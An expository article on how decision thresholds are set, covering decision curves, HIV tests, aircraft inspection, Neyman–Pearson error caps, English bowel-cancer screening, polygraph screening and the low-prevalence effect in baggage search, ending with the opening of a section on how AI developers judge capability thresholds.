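A *decision curve* extends the table to a range of threshold probabilities. It plots the net benefit of a test or model against the threshold, next to a line for acting on everyone and a flat line at zero for acting on no one. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, write that the curves are still widely misunderstood, and suggest relabelling the axes as "benefit" and "preference". The method has become popular nonetheless. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*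 reports that a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, found more than 3,400 results for 2022 alone.

### HIV tests and cracks in aircraft

In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) complained that people in many important fields did not even appreciate the idea of adjusting a cutoff to the situation. His two main examples were blood tests for HIV and inspections of aircraft for cracks. He and his colleagues returned to both in 2000.

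The HIV tests measured the optical density of a processed blood sample, and each manufacturer chose the cutoff for its own test. Swets and colleagues could find no published reasons for these choices. Three widely used tests had quite different operating points:

| Test | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Slope at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 17% | 0.40 |
| Second | 92% | 5% | 1.20 |
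| Third | 79% | 12% | 1.15 |

The first two tests were about equally accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.97. The first simply had a looser cutoff, so it found three more of every 100 infections but gave more than three times as many false alarms. Swets and colleagues found it hard to imagine a good reason for approving both for the same settings.

The manufacturers had set the cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm means distress and further testing. The cutoffs also stayed the same across populations, although estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that if each kind of error were equally harmful in every population,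 the best slope would range from about 3,000 for the low-risk donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

Metz's condition can also give the cost ratio that would justify an existing cutoff. For the first test, that ratio is about 8,300 among low-risk donors and 3 at a methadone clinic. A ratio in the thousands is defensible for donated blood, because a miss could infect the recipient. A ratio of only 3 is much harder to defend at the methadone clinic, where nearly half the people were infected.

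False alarms were a serious problem in low-risk groups. Swets and colleagues describe a company that screens its employees, 0.3% of whom have HIV, and runs a second, more conclusive test on anyone who tests positive. According to estimates from the early 1990s, a person who tested positive on both had only a 13% chance of being infected. By 2000, Swets and colleagues reported that better confirmatory tests had made false diagnoses rare and that new treatments had made finding an infection far more valuable. They now argued for testing almost every adult, as the formula predicts when tests become more accurate and diagnosis more beneficial.

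In aircraft inspection, a missed crack can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a sound plane out of service. The danger of a miss suggests a very low cutoff, but cracks are so rare that a low cutoff would ground an unworkable number of sound planes. Swets and colleagues found a few tentative mentions of the cost-weighted method in the inspection literature, but no one who had used it, even in an experiment.

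A large US Air Force study in the 1970s, known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel", showed that inspectors were in effect each using their own cutoff instead. The Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that uses magnetic fields. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Some of this spread came from differences in skill, since average accuracy varied from excellent at some bases to little better than chance at others, but skill alone would not produce such a wide range. Swets and colleagues found no sign that anyone had responded to the problem.

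Cockpit alarms had the opposite problem, a shared cutoff that was too low. Airlines and other buyers typically specified a high sensitivity and no limit on false alarms, so manufacturers supplied warnings that went off very often. Officials wondered whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was real. The formula ignores this possibility because it treats each false alarm as having a fixed cost. If frequent false alarms make pilots slower to react to real ones, lowering the cutoff reduces the value of every true positive, and the best cutoff is higher than the formula suggests.

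Some fields did adopt the method. By 2000, commercial weather forecasters had been using the formula for more than 25 years. In medicine, convenience still influences many cutoffs. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out that guidelines often use round or memorable values, which are easy to apply but expose patients to extra risk if the best threshold lies elsewhere.

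### Accuracy in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often avoid the question of costs by reporting *accuracy*, the share of cases a model classifies correctly. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences that were not about health, accuracy was the most common measure in papers on yes-or-no classification, and more than half of them reported it. At the health conference, the area under the ROC curve was more common than accuracy.

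Maximising accuracy, or minimising total mistakes, implies an L of 1 and a threshold probability of 50%. Flores and colleagues object that few patients would accept this equal weighting in prostate cancer screening, where a miss can mean death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Accuracy is also a nearly useless measure of success for rare conditions. In the running example, the most accurate cutoff, 3.3, finds only 10 of the 100 sick people. Its accuracy is 99.05%, compared with 99% for flagging nobody.

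Flores and colleagues show that the area under the curve, which Smits recommended, also depends on assumptions about costs. For a calibrated model, the area amounts to an average of performance over many cost ratios, weighted according to the model's own predictions. If the model mostly predicts low probabilities, low threshold probabilities get more weight. But the predictions estimate what will happen, and there is no reason they should also determine how bad a missed cancer is.

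They prefer the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 if the person had the condition, 0 if not). It equals the average cost of errors when every threshold probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be the right one. Since many of those thresholds make no sense for any given decision, Flores and colleagues developed a version that averages only over a plausible range. The choice of range can change which model scores better. In a cancer example, a simple yes-or-no classifier had a better ordinary Brier score than a well-calibrated model that gave probabilities, but the probability model did better over the range of costs that made clinical sense.

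### When nobody knows the costs

The main objection to the cost-weighted method is that it needs values for profit and loss, which are "unknown in most applications" and can't be measured, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*. Hwang and colleagues say this is why medical researchers rarely use Metz's method.

Hwang and colleagues propose choosing relative weights for sensitivity and specificity instead. But this combines prevalence and the costs of error in one number, which makes it harder to judge whether the number is reasonable. For example, giving specificity 90% of the weight implies that a miss is 11 times as bad as a false alarm if prevalence is 1%, but that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss if prevalence is 50%.

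People who can't name an exact cost ratio can often rule out most of the possibilities. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for upper and lower bounds on how many false positives someone would tolerate to find one true positive. For ovarian cancer, one person might accept 16 unnecessary operations to find one cancer, which gives a threshold of 6%, while a more risk-averse person might want a threshold as low as 1%. Few would go above 50%, which would mean that an unnecessary operation was worse than an undetected cancer.

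People who disagree strongly about the costs of error may still agree enough to rule out some cutoffs. Flores and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where the jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Benjamin Franklin put the number at 100, and the median answer in a survey of American law students was five. As threshold probabilities of guilt, these are 91%, 99% and 83%, all of which rule out the 50% threshold that maximises accuracy.

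A range can also be enough to choose between tests. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, stress that a researcher can draw a decision curve without outside data on costs or preferences. If one test has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, the hospital should use it, and nobody has to agree on L. Halpern, Albert and colleagues, in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, similarly use ROC curves to compare the costs of two tests at their best cutoffs for slopes from 0.1 to 3.0.

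Choosing a cutoff for one test is harder, because the best cutoff depends on L. How much this matters depends on how wide the range of plausible values for L is. Suppose that L in the running example is somewhere between 50 and 200, and the clinic uses the cutoff of 1, which is right for 99. If the true value is at either end, the total cost of errors will be only about 10% higher than with the best cutoff, so a rough estimate of L is good enough. But if L could be anywhere between 10 and 1,000, the same cutoff could make the total cost 2.4 times as high as necessary. The best cutoff would flag 202 people at one end of that range and 5,663 at the other, so the clinic can't choose sensibly until it narrows the range.

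Better data may not narrow disagreement about the cutoff. Wynants and colleagues describe how American heart associations lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventive treatment of heart disease in 2013 and a government task force later raised it. Doctors and patients also tend to value outcomes differently.

In other cases there is no range, because nobody has decided what a positive result should lead to. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. Its decision curve suggested a possible benefit over treating everyone or no one. Yet almost 70% of the patients the model classified as high risk in external testing survived to leave hospital. These false alarms would do little harm if doctors responded by monitoring the patients more closely, but could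 kill people if doctors withdrew life support. The decision curve did not account for these harms, and the study warns against using the threshold to limit treatment.

Uncertainty about prevalence makes the best cutoff even more uncertain. Metz's condition depends on L multiplied by the odds of having the disease, so a tenfold error in those odds moves the best cutoff as far as a tenfold error in L. If both are uncertain by a factor of ten, the best cutoff in the running example could vary by 2.3, more than the distance between the average scores of healthy and sick people.

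## Cutoffs set by capacity or a fixed error rate

A programme that can't settle the prevalence or the costs of error can instead start from a maximum false-alarm rate, a minimum sensitivity, or the number of follow-up tests its staff can carry out, and choose the cutoff that performs best within that limit. The English bowel-cancer programme, which began lowering its cutoff in 2026, largely works this way.

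### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson formalized the fixed-error-rate approach in 1933. The analyst chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then looks for the rule that finds the most sick people without exceeding it. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule flags people in order of their results' likelihood ratios, from highest to lowest, until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap.

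In the running example, a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, so the rule amounts to a cutoff. With a cap of 5%, the cutoff is 1.65, the score that 5% of healthy people exceed. The test then finds 64 of the 100 sick people and gives 495 false alarms. The cutoff depends only on the scores of healthy people, not on the prevalence or L.

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with the same two curves. An analyst who minimises total mistakes would use a cutoff of 1 if the two groups were equally common. If the higher-scoring group became twice as common, the cutoff would fall to 0.65 and the false-alarm rate would rise from 16% to 26%. The Neyman–Pearson cutoff stays at 1.65 in both cases. The cost-weighted method also does not guarantee that either error rate will stay below a chosen level, as the review *Imbalanced classification*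 (2020) points out.

Keeping to the cap is harder than it looks. The obvious approach is to test 100 healthy people and choose a cutoff that flags five of them. In simulations, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) found that cutoffs chosen like this broke the cap about half the time, because a sample's highest scores can be unusually low by chance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, restate a solution by Tong and colleagues. It ranks the scores of *n* healthy people from lowest to highest. If the cutoff is the *k*th score and the cap is α, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the cap is at most

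Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The analyst uses the lowest score that keeps this chance acceptably small. With 100 healthy people, a 5% cap and a 5% tolerance for breaking it, the cutoff may flag only one of the 100. In the running example, this caution would usually reduce sensitivity from 64% to less than half. With fewer than 59 healthy people, none of their scores is high enough to give the guarantee.

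The same method can cap misses instead, but the analyst then needs scores from people known to be sick, again at least 59 of them to guarantee a sensitivity of 95%. A cap on false alarms requires no known positives, so operators can set the alarm level on a radiation monitor from ordinary background readings.

### A fixed number of follow-up tests

Setting the cutoff by capacity requires even less information. If a clinic has 500 follow-up appointments for every 10,000 people it screens, it can invite the 500 with the highest scores without knowing which of them are sick. In the running example, the cutoff would be 1.70 and the clinic would find 62 of the 100 sick people. With 1,000 appointments, the cutoff would fall to 1.32 and the clinic would find 75.

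Metz's condition gives the cost ratio at which each of these cutoffs would be optimal. The ratio is 24 with 500 appointments and 52 with 1,000. Hiring more staff therefore more than doubles the implied harm of a missed case, although the disease has not changed.

A capacity limit can also move the cutoff in the wrong direction. Suppose prevalence rises from 1% to 10% and the clinic still has 500 appointments. More people have high scores, so the cutoff has to rise to 2.27, and the clinic misses about 600 of the 1,000 sick people. The implied cost ratio falls to 0.7, as if a miss were less harmful than a false alarm. If the clinic had kept the original ratio of 24, the cutoff would have fallen to 0.51.

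### The English bowel-cancer test

The National Health Service (NHS) in England posts a home test to people aged 50 to 74 every two years. They return a stool sample, and a laboratory measures the blood in it, which can be a sign of cancer or of polyps, growths that may become cancerous. The NHS offers people whose results are above the cutoff further tests, usually a colonoscopy, in which a clinician examines the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps. England has been using a cutoff of 120 micrograms of haemoglobin, the red protein in blood, per gram of faeces.

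In 2018 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, proposed starting at a manageable cutoff and lowering it as far as possible, down to 20. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced that England would lower its cutoff from 120 to 80, starting in February 2026 and reaching the whole country by March 2028. Scotland and Wales already used 80. According to Cancer Research UK's *Quality improvements and future optimisation of bowel cancer screening*, the committee still considers 20 optimal and recommends working towards it as capacity allows.

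The figure of 20 came from a form of cost weighting. For the committee, Whyte, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Optimising Bowel Cancer Screening*, modelled strategies with different cutoffs, age ranges and intervals between tests. They valued each year of life in full health at £20,000 and subtracted the costs of screening and treatment. With no limit on colonoscopies, the best strategy was to test everyone from 50 to 74 every year with a cutoff of 20. They then looked for the best strategy at three levels of capacity:

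| Colonoscopies available per year | Best cutoff | Ages tested, every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 161 | 51–65 |
| 70,000 | 153 | 50–70 |
| 90,000 | 124 | 50–74 |

The first row was close to the programme's capacity at the time, and the last was an optimistic forecast. The journal version, *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening*, recommends using new capacity to lower the starting age first and then the cutoff. England followed this order and finished extending screening to people in their fifties in 2025.

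More money would not have produced the missing capacity quickly. Whyte and colleagues explain that a full-time specialist could in theory perform about 1,000 diagnostic colonoscopies a year, a limit set by repetitive strain injury. Clinicians had to have done at least 1,000 colonoscopies before they could do them for the screening programme, and trainees averaged about 50 a year. One NHS adviser estimated that it would take at least ten years to train staff who were doing a simpler bowel examination at the time.

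### Reading the cost ratio from the change

The health department commissioned new estimates from the University of Sheffield before the change. Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, predicted that a cutoff of 80 would produce 36% more positive results each year than one of 120, and that screening would find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) cites these figures and the model's estimate of 867 fewer bowel-cancer deaths a year after 25 years of screening at 80.

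NHS England expects 35% more colonoscopies. Storey's *NHS to change bowel screening* puts the increase at about 34,000 a year, or 51 for each of the 663 extra cancers found. Of those 51, 50 find no cancer, so the programme is acting as if missing a cancer were at least 50 times as bad as an unnecessary colonoscopy. If it judged a missed cancer to be only 20 times as bad, and cancers were the only findings that mattered, it should have left the cutoff at 120.

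This calculation has to use the *extra* tests and cancers. Whyte and Sun's figures imply that lowering the cutoff from 120 to 80 would find one extra cancer for every 43 extra people followed up. Among everyone followed up at 80, the programme would find one cancer for every 15 people, but most of them would also have tested positive at 120.

Their estimates of colonoscopies would put the ratio higher, at 65 for each extra cancer. This is probably too high, because they assume 2.35 colonoscopies for each person in their fifties who attends follow-up. In the 2023 data, 15,201 people aged 54 to 59 attended and had 15,307 colonoscopies, about one each.

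The ratio also depends on what counts as a success. A colonoscopy that removes a high-risk polyp may prevent a cancer, so it is hardly a false alarm. If these polyps count too, the programme performs only about 13 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer or high-risk polyp found.

Here are Whyte and Sun's annual estimates at all six cutoffs. The last column, calculated from the others, compares each cutoff with the one above it.

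| Cutoff | Sensitivity for cancer relative to 120 | People followed up | Cancers found | Extra people followed up per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.00 | 78,522 | 6,292 | – |
| 100 | 1.05 | 90,422 | 6,624 | 36 |
| 80 | 1.11 | 106,863 | 6,955 | 50 |
| 60 | 1.16 | 131,888 | 7,286 | 76 |
| 40 | 1.71 | 178,138 | 10,763 | 13 |
| 20 | 1.92 | 301,425 | 12,088 | 93 |

On these figures, no cost ratio could justify lowering the cutoff from 120 to 80 and then stopping there. Going from 80 to 20 would mean following up 38 more people for each extra cancer found, fewer than the 43 for going from 120 to 80. The first few rows alone suggest that a programme stopping at 80 has a cost ratio between 50 and 75, but the shortage of colonoscopies explains the choice much better.

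These figures are weakly supported, however, because the relative sensitivities come from a 2014 pilot that found only 73 cancers at a cutoff of 20. Of these, 65 were above 40 but only 44 were above 60, which produces the implausibly low figure of 13 in the table. Whyte and Sun had to interpolate the number of cancers above 120 (38) and above 80 (42). The prediction of 663 extra cancers a year therefore rests on a difference of four cancers in the pilot.

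Absolute sensitivity is even less certain, because people with low blood levels did not have colonoscopies, so nobody could count their cancers. For 60-year-olds taking their first test, Whyte and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 17% at a cutoff of 120, 19% at 80 and 33% at 20. They had only six cancers in this group and used a disease model to estimate how many the test had missed. In an earlier analysis of the pilot, Murphy and Gray estimated a sensitivity of 57.5% at a cutoff of 20. The figure of 51 colonoscopies per extra cancer avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two cutoffs, and cancers below both don't affect that difference.

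### When a limit hides a judgement

A fixed limit is very practical because people can check whether a programme is keeping to it. Managers can count positive results and measure waiting times each month, even if they would never agree on how many colonoscopies are worth doing to find one cancer. They can also change the cutoff in stages. NHS England, for example, first tried a cutoff of 80 at eight sites, which found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps.

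Ignoring capacity would also be dangerous, because a cutoff of 20 would nearly triple the number of people needing follow-up compared with 80, and some of those with cancer would wait longer for a diagnosis. Even the move to 80 may lengthen waits in an already overstretched service, according to the charity Bowel Cancer UK's *NHS to increase sensitivity of bowel cancer screening in England* (2026).

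But the number of available colonoscopists doesn't measure how much harm false alarms do. Whyte and Sun estimate that lowering the cutoff to 80 will cause about 31 more perforated bowels and 18 more serious bleeds a year, or one such injury for every 14 extra cancers found. Their long-term model, which they describe as highly uncertain, predicts 3,706 fewer deaths a year at a cutoff of 20 than at 120, compared with 867 fewer at 80. If the model is right, using 80 instead of 20 because of limited capacity leads to more than 2,800 additional deaths a year. A programme that reported only whether it was keeping within its colonoscopy limit could leave these deaths out.

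Like the Youden index, a cap on the false-alarm rate implies a cost ratio that changes with prevalence. In the running example, the 5% cap implies a ratio of 27 at 1% prevalence and 275 at 0.1%.

The best argument for a capacity limit is that a false alarm uses a colonoscopy that another patient needs. A programme can estimate this loss. Whyte and Sun recommend comparing how often colonoscopies find cancer in screening, in patients with symptoms and in *surveillance*, the repeat examinations of people who have already had polyps removed. They also suggest calculating the net monetary benefit of each additional colonoscopy.

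In their data, surveillance of people from the screening programme found 25 cancers in 5,288 examinations in 2023, or one in 212, while examining the people added by lowering the cutoff to 80 should find about one in 43. These rates suggest that the limit on screening depends partly on how the NHS divides its colonoscopies among patients, which it could change without training more staff. The rates alone don't show that the NHS should do less surveillance, because surveillance also prevents cancers by removing new polyps.

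## Screening for very rare threats: polygraphs and airport baggage

In bowel-cancer screening, a colonoscopy can show whether a positive result was a false alarm. Agencies that use polygraphs to screen their own staff for spies have no comparable follow-up test, and spies are much rarer than cancers. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that in this situation any cutoff either flags too many innocent employees or misses too many spies, which raises the question of whether agencies should rely on polygraph screening at all.

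A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. Eleven US federal agencies were using it to screen employees when the Council's committee reviewed the science behind the practice, particularly as it applied to the Department of Energy's laboratories.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

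The committee summarised the trade-off with a *false positive index*, the number of innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches. In the notation of the earlier sections,

false positive index = [(1 − P)/P] × (false-alarm rate / sensitivity)

The first factor is the odds against guilt, and the second is one divided by the likelihood ratio of a positive result.

The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90, compared with 0.92 in the running example. The committee thought 0.90 was better than polygraphs achieve in the field, partly because most of the evidence came from mock crimes, so these figures are optimistic. It also considered 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The counts for suspects below use the same error rates.

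| People tested | Share of guilty caught | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | False positive index | Share of flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees (10 spies) | 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Employees (10 spies) | 20% | 2 | 39 | 20 | 5% |
| Suspects (5,000 guilty) | 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Suspects (5,000 guilty) | 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 98% |

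With the looser cutoff, the test flags 200 innocent employees for each spy it catches, but when used on criminal suspects it flags only one innocent person for every five guilty ones. Tightening the cutoff reduces this ratio of innocent to guilty tenfold, while testing suspects instead of employees reduces it a thousandfold. A detective who has seen the polygraph work well on suspects could therefore be badly wrong about its value for screening staff. The stricter cutoff classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

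A somewhat better test would not solve the problem. The committee assumed that scores follow two normal curves of equal width, as in the running example. On that assumption, a test would need an area under the curve of about 0.998 to catch 80% of the spies with only one false alarm for each spy caught.

Ten spies in 10,000 is an illustration, since nobody knows how many spies an agency employs. The National Research Council thought rough bounds were still possible, and noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If the true rate were ten times that, or one in 10,000, the index at the looser cutoff would be about 2,000.

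### Suspicious and friendly cutoffs

The committee called a cutoff that catches most spies "suspicious" and one that catches few of them "friendly".

With a suspicious cutoff, an agency has to investigate or sideline about 1,600 people to find eight spies. An earlier commission on FBI security reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and that the officers concerned were in practice suspended, some for years, with a devastating effect on morale. False alarms can also harm national security, because agencies lose experts they can't easily replace and good candidates decide not to apply.

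Several agencies seemed to prefer friendly cutoffs, judging by how few people failed. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, in which 290 people (3%) reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. A cutoff that flagged 3% of innocent people would catch about 47% of spies if the accuracy index were 0.90, and about 24% if it were 0.80.

The FBI gave polygraph tests to about 700 staff after discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen had spied for 15 years. Fewer than 1% had results that the bureau could not resolve. The National Research Council judged that if Hanssen had been tested three times over those years, he would probably have done considerable damage before being detected, even without trying to beat the test.

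The case for a friendly cutoff is that a test can deter people it would not detect. Someone tempted to sell secrets may decide against it if a polygraph is due next year, and some examinees confess to things the charts alone would not have revealed. Deterrence probably works better when employees don't know where the cutoff is, and it would weaken if they all knew that nobody ever failed. The committee found deterrence plausible but was struck by how little research there was on it.

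With a friendly cutoff, a pass is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. In the example, an employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test and about a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing it. With the suspicious cutoff, the chance after passing is still about 1 in 4,200. Yet the committee found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that a person who passes is "cleared".

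If managers act on this belief and relax other precautions, the test could do more harm than good. Suppose every spy does the same amount of damage and the friendly cutoff catches two of the ten. If relaxed precautions let the remaining eight do just 25% more damage each, the benefit of the test is gone. With the suspicious cutoff, the two remaining spies would each have to do five times as much damage as before to cancel the benefit.

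A polygraph deters spies better if they believe it is accurate, but managers need to know that it is not, or it may falsely reassure them. An agency would find it hard to convince its staff that the test is accurate without also convincing its managers.

### Why the committee left the choice to officials

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph offered the Department of Energy "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. The test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on for employee screening. If they used it anyway, a positive result should lead only to a detailed investigation, not directly to a decision about someone's job.

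The National Research Council committee did not calculate a best cutoff, and it advised against setting policy by quantitative cost-benefit analysis. Many of the necessary figures had only weak scientific support, and the committee saw no scientific basis for putting some of the costs and benefits on a single scale. Reasonable people could disagree greatly about how much morale at a national laboratory was worth compared with a slightly better chance of catching a saboteur, or about how much weight to give the unproven possibility that the test treats ethnic groups differently. Scientists could describe the possible outcomes and estimate their likelihood, but the committee thought that elected officials or their appointees should decide which outcomes to accept.

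This is an argument against false precision, and the committee still reasoned about error costs without putting numbers on them. It pointed out that rejecting an applicant usually does less harm than suspending an experienced scientist, and that rejecting a nuclear physicist is probably a greater loss than rejecting a prospective baggage screener. It said a fairly suspicious cutoff makes sense where false alarms do little harm. It also favoured more suspicious cutoffs for people with access to more sensitive information, if an agency used the polygraph to screen them. Metz's condition moves the cutoff in the same directions.

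### When 200 false alarms are worth it

Whether a false positive index of 200 is too high depends on the cost ratio. Suppose investigating an innocent employee costs one unit, missing a spy costs L units, and every investigation of a spy succeeds. An agency choosing among the committee's two cutoffs, no test, and an investigation of all 10,000 employees would minimise its costs as follows.

| Cost ratio (L) | Cheapest policy |
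|---|---|
| Below about 20 | No test |
| 20 to 260 | Friendly cutoff |
| 260 to 4,200 | Suspicious cutoff |
| Above 4,200 | Investigate everyone |

The suspicious cutoff becomes the better choice when missing a spy is more than 260 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is 260 rather than 200 because the suspicious cutoff catches six more spies than the friendly one but raises 1,559 more false alarms. If an investigation takes one person a week, a ratio of 260 means that missing a spy is as bad as wasting five years of an investigator's time. Many people would consider missing a spy with access to nuclear secrets far worse than that. On these assumptions the suspicious cutoff looks easy to defend, and a large index doesn't by itself show that every cutoff is bad.

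The assumption that investigations succeed is much harder to defend. The National Research Council observed that doctors who screen for very rare conditions either have a far more accurate test than the polygraph or can follow the first test with a better one. The polygraph had no such follow-up test. The Department of Energy's investigations almost always cleared people who had failed the polygraph, unless they had already made admissions during the examination. This would be expected if nearly all of them were innocent, but it doesn't show that an investigation would expose a careful spy.

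If investigators recognise only one in ten of the spies whom the polygraph flags, flagging a spy is worth only a tenth as much. The cost ratio needed to justify the suspicious cutoff then rises from 260 to 2,600. Adding a second test of similar quality, with the suspicious cutoff on both, would still leave about 40 innocent people for every spy, even if the two tests' errors were independent. To reach even odds, the follow-up test would need a likelihood ratio of 200.

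The ratio L also depends on what happens to employees during the investigation. A discreet check of bank records does little harm, but if the employee loses access to classified work for two years, the cost of a false alarm is many times higher and L falls accordingly. An agency can also reduce L by making espionage harder, as another commission proposed for the Energy Department's laboratories, because each undetected spy then does less damage.

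Some costs fall on everyone tested, such as the anxiety of employees who know that an unreliable machine could put them under suspicion. If such a cost is the same at every cutoff, it belongs in Metz's T and is a reason not to test, but it does not affect the choice of cutoff. The committee expected a suspicious cutoff to cause more anxiety, which would also be a reason against that cutoff. The polygraph is therefore a poor screen mainly because its follow-up is weak and its side effects are serious. A screen with the same index could be worthwhile elsewhere, such as at an airport, where an officer can usually resolve a false alarm by opening the bag.

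### Screeners who move their own cutoff

Airports have a further problem because the test depends partly on the officer's judgment of the X-ray image. The cutoff is how suspicious an image must look before the officer stops the bag, and officers change it without being told to.

People miss a larger share of targets in visual searches when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in artificial displays on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues used simulated X-ray images of baggage and found that the miss rate rose from 20% when half of the bags contained a threat to 46% when 2% did.

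Human screeners become less sensitive as targets become rarer, unlike a blood test with a fixed cutoff. An officer who finds 80% of the threats in an exercise full of them might find little more than half on a shift where threats are rare, so the sensitivity measured in the exercise would overstate the officer's sensitivity on the job.

Most researchers attribute the low-prevalence effect to a stricter cutoff rather than a reduced ability to tell threats from harmless objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1 to 30% of trials to one with targets in 40 to 60%. The cutoff was much stricter in the low-prevalence condition, with an effect size of 1.8 standard deviations, and the shift grew with the difference in prevalence. There was no reliable change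 in people's ability to tell images with a target from images without one.

The size of the shift is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people learn on nearly every trial that there was nothing to find, so they probably come to expect nothing. Airport officers seldom get immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect in the field.

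In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US airport security officers on simulated bags and found that the officers, too, caught a larger share of threats when threats were common. The comparison is confounded by feedback, which the officers received only in the block with frequent threats. But that block also led them to use a looser cutoff in the next one, where threats were rare again and there was no feedback.

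An even larger effect appeared in data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials and found that detection fell steeply as items became rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Whatever the cause, screeners could have a good average detection rate but a very poor one for the rarest weapon.

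Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If such lapses were the main cause everywhere, people should also get worse at telling targets from harmless items when targets are rare, but the pooled studies show no reliable sign of that. The two explanations could still both be partly right, and they call for different remedies. A supervisor can ask an officer who needs too much evidence to stop a bag to stop more of them, while an inattentive officer may need shorter shifts.

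Using a stricter cutoff for rarer threats is rational under Metz's condition if the costs of error stay fixed. If the volunteers' ability did not change in the baggage experiment, the rise in misses from 20% to 46% means that their cutoff rose by about 0.74 standard deviations. In the running example, the same fall in prevalence would raise the best cutoff by 1.95 standard deviations, so by that standard the volunteers adjusted too little. Airport officers, however, settle on a cutoff by habit and expectation, even though the authorities may consider a missed bomb many thousands of times worse than an unnecessary bag search.

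Telling officers about that cost ratio may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence influenced what they found more than reward did.

Most other remedies have been disappointing, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as hard to mitigate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers got feedback. The bursts helped people find rare targets but also increased false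 alarms, which mean opening more bags at an airport but can mean more biopsies in mammography.

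## How AI developers decide that a trigger has been reached

Anthropic has deliberately changed its cutoff for capability triggers and published its reasons. Since 2023, it has moved from tests fixed in advance towards a broad judgement of how dangerous a model might be. In November 2026, it declared one of its capability thresholds met because of what it expected from future models, a day after reporting that its newest model did not seem to have reached that threshold.

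### The sixfold buffer

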